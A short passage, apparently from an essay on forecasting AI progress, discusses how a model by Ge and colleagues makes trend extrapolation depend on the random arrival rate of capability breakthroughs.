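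The critics' case is stronger when a forecast depends on how long the trend will last, because the answer then depends on what drives the trend. Ge and colleagues' second model illustrates this. Suppose that the gains from reasoning run out and that only another breakthrough of the same size can restore the old pace. If such breakthroughs arrive at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in the next four years is 55%. If they arrive once every ten years on average, it is 33%. Seven years of steady growth provide little evidence for choosing between these rates, because on this account the period contains only one such breakthrough.
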